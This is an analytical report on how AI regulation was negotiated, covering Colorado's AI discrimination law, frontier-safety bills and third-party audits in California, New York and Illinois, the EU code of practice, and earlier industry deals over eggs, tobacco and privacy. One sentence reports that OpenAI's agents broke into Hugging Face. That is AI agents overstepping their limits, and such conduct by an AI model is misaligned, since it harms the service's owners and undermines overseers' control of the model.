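The law's start date gave the advocates leverage, because companies had to either bargain or prepare to comply. But the advocates' fallback, letting the law take effect as written, was less secure than it looked. The governor and the attorney general both wanted the law changed, and a legislative majority could postpone it. Rodriguez had opposed postponement because he feared it would only drag out the talks.

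### Five days in August

Rodriguez didn't want to negotiate in a short session that Polis had called mainly to close a budget gap. He told Axios beforehand that his opponents just wanted "to kill my policy" (*Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, 2025). More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on his bill, SB 4, according to an Axios count cited in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*.

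The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) records the parties' positions at the first hearing. Unions, Consumer Reports and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado supported the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Technology Association and the state's school executives asked for amendments, as did the governor's own technology office. NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the bill.

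SB 4, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), would have replaced the duty of care and the impact assessments with disclosures. Deployers would have had to tell people which twenty of their personal characteristics had most influenced the system's output. Developers and deployers would also have been jointly and severally liable for violations of law that the system facilitated, so an injured person could have recovered the full damages from either. A developer would have escaped joint liability if it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and a customer had still misused the system in a way the developer had forbidden or couldn't have foreseen.

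On Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told their colleagues they had a framework for a deal. Rodriguez refused to discuss the details. By later accounts, the deal simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers would share liability. Simon adds that Rodriguez gave up the list of twenty characteristics and offered a three-month delay. Rodriguez said consumer groups, educators, labour and business had all agreed, but representatives of the largest technology companies told The Colorado Sun they had been excluded from the talks.

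Rodriguez also removed the safe harbour that night. A developer could now owe the full damages even if its customer had ignored its instructions. The bill had included joint liability from the start, although The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* describes the Sunday amendment as creating it.

The deal began to collapse on Monday morning. Simon writes that Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment to try to save it, but too late. Facing defeat in the Senate, he replaced the whole bill with text that only moved the 2024 law's start date to 30 June 2026, and both houses passed it easily. Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest.

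### Did the technology industry prefer the old law?

Rodriguez said the industry disliked the compromise so much that it "would rather return to" the 2024 law. The two texts make this believable. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, and a developer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. SB 4 created no new right to sue either, but it left existing rights in place, so a developer could have owed full damages for a customer's breach of anti-discrimination law. A company that sells software to hundreds of employers might well prefer the 2024 law's impact assessments to that liability.

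The industry agreed that liability was the problem. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said no other state had such a system and that it would mean "higher legal risks for all businesses". But she didn't say the chamber preferred the 2024 law, and she thanked Rodriguez for more time to work on it. The Business Software Alliance said Colorado could now write "clearer, more practical rules", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025).

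These statements fit a rival explanation, that companies refused the compromise because they expected a better deal later. An industry-backed bill, HB 1008, was already moving through the House and would have postponed the law to October 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that technology leaders and the governor had hoped for a delay. According to IAPP, Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO (a union federation) and two other groups had accused the industry before the session of changing its demands while lobbying Congress for a ten-year block on such laws.

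An invented example shows why the refusal itself can't settle the question. Suppose the 2024 law would cost a developer 60 units, the compromise 50 and a friendlier deal next year 20. If the developer had to choose between the first two, it would take the compromise. But if it can get a delay, and p is the chance of the friendlier deal, refusing costs it an expected

60(1 − p) + 20p,

which is less than 50 whenever p is above one in four. So this developer may refuse the compromise even though it likes the old law less. A developer that would lose 70 under the compromise also refuses, and from the outside the two look the same.

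The failure of Rodriguez's last concession is some evidence for the rival explanation. If the missing safe harbour had been the only obstacle, withdrawing the amendment should have revived the deal. But only hours were left, and the largest companies had never agreed to the rest of the deal. It was also not obvious at the time that waiting would help them. Soon after the session, Simon wrote that the politics had shifted "decidedly against" the industry. Most likely, companies disliked the deal because of liability and were able to reject it because a delay was available.

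### The governor's working group

In October 2025 Polis assembled a working group with members from technology, business, labour and the law. MeriTalk reports that it also included representatives of consumers, hospitals and school districts. The group met behind closed doors with an outside facilitator, and on 17 March 2026 Polis announced that its members had unanimously agreed on a framework.

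The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes how the group solved the problem of liability. A developer and a deployer would each be liable for their own share of the fault, and a developer would not be at fault if a customer used its system in a way the developer hadn't intended, marketed or contracted for. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 30% at fault. Under joint liability, the applicant could collect all $100,000 from the developer, for example if the employer had gone bankrupt. Under the group's framework, the developer would normally owe $30,000.

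Rodriguez turned the framework into SB 26-189 and called the two a "98%" match, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revisions to Landmark AI Regulations* (2026). Some of the differences made the bill stricter. The framework gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties, while the final law gives them 60 and ends this grace period in 2030. The law also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discrimination, which the framework had left alone.

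The Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. It cleared the legislature on 12 May, a day before the session had to end, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The table compares the 2024 law, SB 4 (with the reported Sunday changes) and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 law | Failed compromise, August 2025 | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, with yearly impact assessments | None, but developers analyse the risk of illegal discrimination | None, but developers describe known risks and limits |
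| What people learn | That AI is being used, and how it reached an unfavourable decision | That AI is being used, and which data it used | That AI is being used, and its role in an unfavourable decision |
| Correction and appeal | Correct data; appeal to a human if technically feasible | See and correct data; no appeal | Correct data; human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Developer's liability for a customer's discrimination | No special rule | Joint and several; safe harbour for misuse removed on Sunday | By share of fault, and only for intended uses |
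| New right to sue | None | None | None |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | May 2026 | January 2027 |

In August 2025, the advocates were already willing to give up much of what they lost between 2024 and 2026. Unions and consumer groups had testified for SB 4, which dropped the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Compared with SB 4, the 2026 law is weaker on joint liability but adds a right to human review.

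The 2026 law also makes allowances for particular sectors, including health care, insurers, creditors and educational institutions (Holland & Knight, 2026). These allowances may be why the state's hospital association and school executives testified for the bill.

### What changed between the two rounds

The negotiators had five months instead of five days, and technology companies took part from the start. But Polis had picked the group's members himself, so their unanimity doesn't show that everyone outside the group agreed. The companies also faced a deadline again, because the 2024 law would take effect on 30 June if the legislature did nothing before it adjourned in May.

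President Trump's December executive order against state AI laws came while the group was meeting and made the advocates' fallback look worse. The members met in private, so it is hard to know how much the order influenced them. Technology companies were also unhappy with the 2024 law, and critics blamed it for the software company Palantir's decision in February to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

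Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, a few weeks after the group had finished, so the lawsuit came too late to explain the agreement. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the 2024 law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because developers would have to consider race or sex to reduce bias. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 law that summer.

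The litigation may help explain why the bill passed so quickly in May, since a court had by then blocked the 2024 law that advocates might have held out for. It doesn't explain why the 2026 law has no duty to prevent discrimination, because Rodriguez had already left that duty out of SB 4. xAI's challenge was still pending when Polis signed the 2026 law and could have delayed the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

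The biggest change was probably in the terms. The clause that had caused the August deal to collapse was gone, and the companies had got a better deal by waiting. That would make sense if delay hurt them less than it hurt the advocates, although they may also have been lucky with the governor and the federal government.

### Had the advocates given up too much?

The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and consumer groups, called the law "a good first step". Its spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, was encouraged that there was now "a path to hold developers accountable". Her view had some basis, because the law explicitly provides that a developer can be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws.

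Other advocates were less satisfied. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill at its May hearing. But Consumer Reports, the legal group Towards Justice, a local of the Communications Workers of America and the research institute Data & Society asked for amendments. All four had supported SB 4 the previous August. The Chamber of Commerce also wanted amendments, though Furman thought the bill struck "a reasonable balance".

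Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, told The Colorado Sun that the bill "does nowhere near enough to protect the people of Colorado". He wanted consumers to be able to sue, but he voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none. His vote makes sense if the realistic alternative was a law that nobody would enforce. An advocate who expected the 2024 law to survive in court could reasonably have rejected the bill and pushed for more.

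The bargaining continues. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must disclose and when they must offer human review, and he has to consult both advocates and developers. He may also clarify when a system "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law applies to that system.

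## How were the rules for frontier AI developers negotiated in the states and the European Union?

Colorado's advocates gave up yearly impact assessments and never regained them. Frontier AI safety advocates lost a similar check, the third-party audit, in California in 2024 and again in 2025, but won it in Illinois in 2026.

Most frontier AI laws let each developer write its own safety plan and then require the developer to follow it. An audit lets the state check compliance without relying on the developer's word.

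### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the most demanding of the bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards.

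SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis of the successor bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the computing power cost $100 million, the fines could have reached $10 million and then $30 million.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should handle frontier safety. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Senator Scott Wiener amended it. Wiener made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in August 2024 the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

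Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to harmless uses of a model. Neither objection concerned audits. In June 2025 the experts he had appointed after the veto recommended third-party assessment, so advocates could now cite the governor's own panel when they asked for audits.

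### How audits entered and left SB 53

Wiener based SB 53 on the experts' report but left audits out at first. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action again sponsored the bill, this time with the Secure AI Project. On 16 July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added audits despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

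Under the July text, an auditor would have reported each year on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have listed any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check, which would have discouraged developers from making vague promises. The attorney general would have received only a high-level summary, while the developer kept the full report.

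The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. But it accepted that few qualified auditors existed, so it put off the first audits until 2030 and hoped the requirement would create a market for auditors. The delay probably made audits easier to give up in negotiations, because none would be due for more than four years.

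Legislators deleted the clause in early September. In its analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the deletion first among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Another change took whistleblower protection away from contractors, including outside testers. Developers would no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally. The San Francisco Public Press found that developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if the theft led to death or injury.

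In July, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. After these concessions, the trade groups thanked legislators in September for the improvements, but they kept the same formal position and again asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. The concessions may still have made them lobby less hard, and Newsom signed the bill.

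Anthropic was not a registered supporter of SB 53 in July but had become one by September. Its letter praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. By then the bill no longer required audits, so the endorsement doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted them.

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. The final law partly does this by letting California's emergency services office accept a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least as strict as the state's. Google took no public position, and Meta funded a super PAC to resist regulation.

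### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still negotiating. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in SB 53, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that the bill dealt better with stolen model weights, because a theft could count as an incident before anyone was hurt.

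New York's governor can ask for amendments to a bill that the legislature has already passed. MultiState (2025) suggested that Governor Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, which would make it harder to accuse the states of creating a patchwork of laws. She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to align much of it with SB 53, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

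California's compromise had therefore lowered what New York's advocates could expect. Developers could ask Hochul for terms they already had to meet in California, and advocates who had endorsed those terms there could hardly argue that they were worthless.

Accounts conflict about what happened to the audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a requirement similar to Illinois's, which was then "quietly stripped" during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. According to the Springfield Business Journal, New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply. In July 2025, the California committee called audits the most significant difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53. Its September comparison didn't mention them, although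 SB 53 had by then lost its own audits, which should have made the difference greater. The yearly audit may therefore have been removed from the RAISE Act before the bill reached Hochul.

### Illinois

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced on 4 February (PPC Land, 2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill would have freed frontier developers from liability even if a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped to write stricter liability bills, said the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement.

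Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. That bill would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

By May both companies supported SB 315, which followed the California and New York laws but added a yearly independent audit. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

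TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that legislators had looked into the market and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms able to do the work (Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). A year earlier, California's committee had expected such a market to take until 2030 to develop.

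The Secure AI Project supported the audit requirement, and it and Anthropic both raised concerns about the details. Legislators then specified what an audit should include, who could carry it out and how auditors must protect confidential information. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but legislators delayed the audit requirement until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

Neither company got its earlier terms on liability. The Capitol News Illinois account of the final bill mentions no liability shield. Under a late amendment, the bill gives private citizens no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the bill.

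In the table, the second fine is the limit for repeat offences.

| | Yearly audit | Largest fines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | 10%, then 30% of training computing costs | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | From 2030 | $1 million, then $10 million | Weakened in September |
| SB 53, final text | No | $1 million | Law |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Accounts differ | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended at signature |
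| RAISE Act, amended text | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Law |
| SB 315, 2026 | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Law |

Advocates in Illinois won the audits they wanted in a bill with small fines and no new right to sue. For a company with billions in revenue, a $3 million fine matters less than an auditor's finding that it broke its own safety rules. But the effect of an audit depends a good deal on who can read the findings, and under the July text of California's SB 53, the public would have seen them only in anonymised summaries.

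### California's second attempt

In September 2026 California returned to outside checks with SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills from 2025 that focused on auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53, wrote AB 1405. As first proposed, it would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models.

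The original version of SB 813 also offered developers some protection in lawsuits in return for certification. OpenAI's preferred bill in Illinois had offered much more protection in exchange for a safety plan that nobody would check.

Neither bill originally required frontier developers to hire an auditor. But a register and a licensing system weaken the industry's best argument against compulsory audits, that nobody is qualified to do them. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing different ways to organise outside checks in California, and neither disputed the need for them.

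### The EU's code of practice

In the European Union, negotiators worked out the details after the law passed. The AI Act became law in 2024 and sets general duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. That autumn, developers, researchers and civil society groups began negotiating a code of practice on how to meet those duties.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way. The European Commission could also have imposed its own rules if the code had been late or inadequate. A developer's fallback was therefore much worse than in California, where a veto could leave it with no new duties.

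The Commission's AI Office ran the process, which had nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

All participants could comment on the drafts, but model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs had a reason to meet developers separately, because only the developers knew what their models could do and what a given test would cost. But developers also have an incentive to misstate such information, and civil society groups could not challenge it in the separate workshops.

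Rights groups also disliked how the drafts changed. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they could consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk had less reason to object, since the required list still included cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

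The final code requires developers to have outside evaluators test the most powerful models, with two main exceptions. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception addresses the shortage of auditors that also worried California's legislators.

These European evaluators test the model itself and may find a danger that the company's tests missed. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that promises poor tests can pass by running them all.

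Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code, though Google warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

OpenAI agreed to sign in July 2025, shortly before it asked Newsom to recognise international frameworks. If California had agreed, the company could have satisfied the state with work it was already doing for Europe.

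### What a supportive developer changes

A developer that supports a bill makes it more likely to pass, which worsens the fallback of the developers that still oppose it. In the earlier example, a threatened law of strictness 100 had a 40% chance of passing, and the two sides could agree on any voluntary standard between 40 and 63. If one developer's support raises that chance to 70%, the bargaining zone moves to between 70 and 84. The other developers would then accept much stricter terms without being convinced that the law is cheap or sensible.

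A company's support also gives legislators an answer to complaints about cost, as Anthropic's did with SB 53. But a supporter can shape the bill in its own interest. In July 2025 California's committee took SB 53's revenue threshold of $100 million from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Advocates who rely on one company's endorsement may find it hard to demand more than that company will accept, as Wiener found when he amended SB 1047 for Anthropic. He gave up some of the bill's enforcement powers, but Anthropic's letter about the amended bill was cautious, and the governor vetoed it.

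Supportive developers don't seem to have converted many opponents. TechNet kept its objections in California, where one developer supported the bill, and in Illinois, where two did. Meta refused to sign in Europe although nearly all its main rivals had. In Illinois, the developers' support probably influenced legislators more than opponents. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a "fierce tech lobby" against SB 315 that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, and no House member voted against the bill. A representative who might have worried about driving AI companies away could see that two of the largest wanted it.

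Advocates disagreed less openly over these laws than over children's chatbots. They differed mainly over which compromises to accept. The Secure AI Project kept supporting SB 53 after the bill lost its audit requirement, while Tsalidis publicly preferred New York's stricter text. In Europe, they disagreed over which harms the rules should cover.

### Why did audits succeed in 2026?

The year's best-known safety incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, came too late to influence the Illinois law. It happened days after Pritzker signed the law and about six weeks after the final House vote. The incident may have helped California's SB 813 and AB 1405 pass later that summer, though both bills were more than a year old by then. It also seems to have changed OpenAI's position on SB 53.

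Developers' wish for uniform rules explains much of SB 315, but not its yearly audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the two earlier state laws. OpenAI told Munis that it hoped the state laws would inform a national framework, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created one without Congress. But Illinois departs from the other two states by requiring a yearly audit. A company that cared only about uniformity should have opposed that requirement, as TechNet did.

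A developer might still accept an audit requirement in one state if that helped get the same text adopted in other states. It would probably have one safety framework for the whole country, so a single yearly audit could satisfy every state that copied the requirement.

Advocates were in a stronger position in Illinois because they had less to lose by holding out for audits. In California in 2025, insisting on audits could have meant another year with no frontier AI law. By 2026, California already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and New York's law was due to take effect in January 2027. An Illinois bill without audits would have added little to these laws.

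The earlier laws also made audits easier for developers to accept. If a company must already write and follow a safety framework, an audit adds only the auditor's fee and the risk that the auditor will find a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI may have thought that risk was small, or even that an audit would expose less careful rivals.

This and the growth of the auditing market that Didech described seem the most likely explanation for the return of audits. The deletion of audits from SB 53 also now looks less harmful to advocates than it did at the time, because the weak law they accepted in 2025 improved their position the following year. But a weak law can also set a bad precedent for other states, as Tech Oversight California warned the weakened SB 243 would and as New York's lower fines show.

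## How have other industries and civil society groups reached agreements?

In 2011 American egg farmers complained, as AI developers do now, that one state after another was writing its own rules, so they signed a pact with the group that campaigned for those rules. Cigarette makers had tried to settle with their opponents in 1997, and in 2018 technology companies accepted a privacy law to avoid a ballot measure. Of the three deals, only the privacy deal became law.

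### Egg farmers and the Humane Society

About 95% of American eggs came from hens in conventional cages, which typically gave each bird 67 square inches of floor, less than a sheet of office paper. The Humane Society of the United States wanted to end the use of cages altogether. Its greatest success came in 2008, when Californians voted to ban conventional cages starting in 2015 (Greene and Cowan, 2014, *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare*). United Egg Producers (UEP), a cooperative whose members kept at least 90% of the country's laying hens, had spent $10 million opposing the ban. In WATTAgNet's *Egg producers hear case for laying hen welfare agreement*, UEP's president, Gene Gregory, asks whether farmers can keep spending millions on such fights.

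UEP's fallback was to keep fighting ballot initiatives, which twenty-four states allowed. Gregory thought the industry would lose them however much it spent. The Humane Society's fallback looked strong, because activists in Washington State were about to hand in more than 350,000 signatures, according to KNKX's *Deal suspends chicken cage ballot measures*.

But Iowa, which had almost twice as many laying hens as any other state, had no ballot initiative process, and neither did Pennsylvania, Indiana, Texas or Minnesota. By Greene and Cowan's figures, those five states had 122 million of the country's 282 million hens. A federal law would cover all of those hens, while ballot campaigns could affect them only indirectly, through rules on eggs sold in other states.

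Both sides could see most of this. The producers didn't know whether the Humane Society would settle for anything short of cage-free farming. Then they got a tip that its president, Wayne Pacelle, might accept "enriched" cages, which are larger and have perches, nesting boxes and scratching areas. Pacelle had seen such cages on European farms. In March 2011 a UEP vice-president, Chad Gregory, met Pacelle and asked whether he would accept them, and whether the Humane Society would withdraw its Washington measure and stop its lawsuits and undercover investigations. The producers already knew a good deal about the Humane Society's fallback, and the talks began because they had also learned something about its reservation value.

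The egg producers and the Humane Society signed on 7 July, the day before signatures for the Washington ballot measure were due. They agreed to ask Congress for a law that would replace conventional cages with enriched ones by the end of 2029, almost double each hen's space, require labels on egg cartons and override state laws on hen housing. The Humane Society dropped its measures in Washington and Oregon. Each side also promised not to support new state laws on cage space, or lawsuits and investigations against the other, according to WATTAgNet's *Egg producers, Humane Society reach agreement on layer housing standards*. The Humane Society lost less by dropping its measures because the governors of both states had meanwhile signed laws phasing in enriched cages (AVMA's *Groups want national henhousing law*).

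Neither house of Congress voted on the bill, although 153 members of the House cosponsored the first version. Cattle and pork producers feared that rules for hens would lead to rules for their own animals. To reassure them, UEP and the Humane Society limited the bill to eggs and reportedly agreed to abandon it if anyone tried to add other livestock. The farm groups opposed it anyway, and Congress left it out of the farm bill it passed in 2014. Agri-Pulse's *Egg producers, Humane Society end joint effort on Egg Bill* (2014) reports that UEP then gave up on the legislation and that the two sides let their agreement lapse.

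Some animal advocates had objected from the start that HSUS had to fulfill its side of the deal first. Friends of Animals' *Deal struck between HSUS and egg producers* complained that the ballot measures ended immediately, while the central change for hens was 18 years away.

An invented example shows why the Humane Society might sign anyway. Suppose its state campaigns are worth 40 units to it and a federal law is worth 100. If it signs and the bill fails, it can go back to its campaigns, but the delay will have cost it 10 units. If p is the chance that the bill passes, signing is better when

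100p + 30(1 − p) > 40,

which is true whenever p is above one in seven. A group can reasonably sign a deal that will probably fail, as long as it can return to its old threat.

The Humane Farming Association, a rival animal group, argued in *Industry Drops Egg Bill* (2014) that the damage would last because the Humane Society was now on record as accepting a kind of cage. If that endorsement permanently set the Humane Society's campaigns back another 20 units, the bill would need a better than one-in-three chance of passing to be worth the risk. The association also claimed that UEP had never expected the bill to pass and mainly wanted the endorsement. UEP lobbied for the bill for more than two years, which suggests that it wanted the law as well, but it benefited from the truce whether or not Congress passed the bill.

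### Cigarette makers and a divided health movement

In the mid-1990s American cigarette makers faced class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general and individual smokers, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was trying to regulate their products. If they didn't settle, they would have to keep fighting in court, and nobody could say how much they might lose.

Health advocates' fallback was to let the lawsuits and the FDA's efforts continue. Its value depended partly on whether the FDA had the legal power it claimed. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not, as the Independent Institute notes in a review of a book on tobacco politics. So advocates who had counted on the FDA in 1997 had a weaker fallback than they thought.

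The largest tobacco companies, most of the attorneys general and a group of trial lawyers reached a settlement on 20 June 1997, according to *The Tobacco Deal*. The companies would have paid $368.5 billion over 25 years, restricted their advertising and committed to cutting youth smoking by 60% within ten years. In return, the settlement would have ended the current lawsuits, made future ones extremely difficult and capped the companies' liability. It would also have limited the FDA's authority over tobacco. Multinational Monitor, which lists these terms, suggested that the promise on youth smoking might exist only "on paper". Most of the terms needed an act of Congress.

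One health advocate, Matthew Myers, the general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, had taken part in the talks. Some of his colleagues thought someone should speak for public health in the talks, since nobody could stop them. Most thought it wrong for health groups to negotiate secretly with the industry. Others worried that people would mistake his presence for the movement's approval. Myers had no authority to commit anyone else, so the companies had the consent of one respected advocate and could only guess how many others would follow him.

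Michael Pertschuk, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission and a veteran anti-smoking campaigner, told the story of the tobacco settlement in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). Washington Monthly's review, *What Were They Smoking* (2001), describes two camps. Advocates such as Stanton Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, saw the settlement as an industry ploy and wanted to drive the companies into bankruptcy. They preferred to work in states and cities because they thought Washington would always weaken a reform. The former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA commissioner David Kessler believed Congress could pass a good law but kept asking for a stronger one.

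Glantz's side rejected the June terms because it thought its fallback was better than almost any federal deal, while Koop and Kessler rejected them because they thought a better federal deal was available. In July, a committee Koop and Kessler chaired called for large increases in tobacco taxes, an end to exposure to secondhand smoke and compulsory insurance cover for treatment to quit smoking. Reason's *Let's Make a Deal* dismissed this as a wish list and quoted a warning that each added demand made a settlement less likely.

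By signing the settlement in June 1997, the tobacco companies may have encouraged health groups to demand more. Until then, outsiders could only guess what the industry would pay to end the lawsuits. Afterwards they knew it would pay at least $368.5 billion, and it was natural to suspect that it would pay more. The Senate Commerce Committee passed a bill based on the settlement, and health groups lobbied successfully to make it stricter. The companies then turned against the bill and ran television advertisements calling it a huge tax increase. The bill died in the Senate on 17 June 1998. The health groups had overestimated either how much more the industry would concede or their ability to pass a law without its support.

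Many public health experts came to see the settlement's failure as "a historic missed opportunity", according to Blackwell's description of Pertschuk's book. Advocates who share Glantz's view can answer that the alternative turned out fairly well. The states later settled their own lawsuits for $243 billion, about two-thirds of the sum in the June terms, and Congress never capped what smokers could win in court. But *Smoke-Filled Rooms* points out that the state settlements worked like an extra tax of about 40 cents in most years, so smokers bore most of the cost.

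However, Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009. Whether the advocates made a mistake depends on how one weighs a decade of federal regulation against smokers' right to sue, and on whether Congress would have enacted the original terms. Many members might have refused to protect cigarette makers from lawsuits even if the health groups had been united.

### A ballot measure in exchange for a privacy law

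The California deal began with Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who paid to put a consumer privacy measure before the state's voters. He worked on it with two friends, Mary Stone Ross and Rick Arney. According to IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, the measure would have let people sue for $1,000 per violation. KQED's *Compromise May Keep Privacy Initiative Off November Ballot* reported that legislators would have needed a 70% vote to change it.

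If no deal was reached, Mactaggart could go to the voters in November, because he had a measure ready to qualify for the ballot. He announced that he was "content either way" (Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*), and the measure made that claim more believable.

The companies' fallback was a ballot campaign that they might lose and that experts thought could cost well over $100 million, according to The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018). The sender of one industry email it obtained told recipients to assume a ballot fight and to "determine your appetite to fight".

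Mactaggart couldn't directly see how willing the companies were to fight. Word spread that his opponents would spend $100 million, but CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018) reports that the money never materialised. The opposition committee raised a little over $2 million. Governing reported that Facebook gave the committee $200,000 but withdrew its support on the day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, finished testifying to Congress about privacy. Some companies wanted to fight, others wanted to compromise, and a few thought the dispute didn't concern them. The industry could easily have afforded the campaign, but that didn't make any one company willing to pay for it.

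Two legislators, Bob Hertzberg and Ed Chau, took the text of the measure to the companies and asked, "What could you live with? What would make you walk away from a deal?" Bargaining theory suggests that companies will exaggerate their objections, but with the ballot measure approaching, they couldn't credibly call every clause a deal breaker. Most picked the same one, the right to sue. Mactaggart recalled many industry representatives telling him that they didn't mind most of the measure but hated that clause.

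Mactaggart and his partners agreed that people could sue only over data breaches, as long as the attorney general would enforce the rest of the law strictly and have the money to do it. Mactaggart saw lawsuits as a means of enforcement and was content to use another. He never bargained with the companies face to face. The legislature sent him drafts, and he and his lawyer marked what they would accept.

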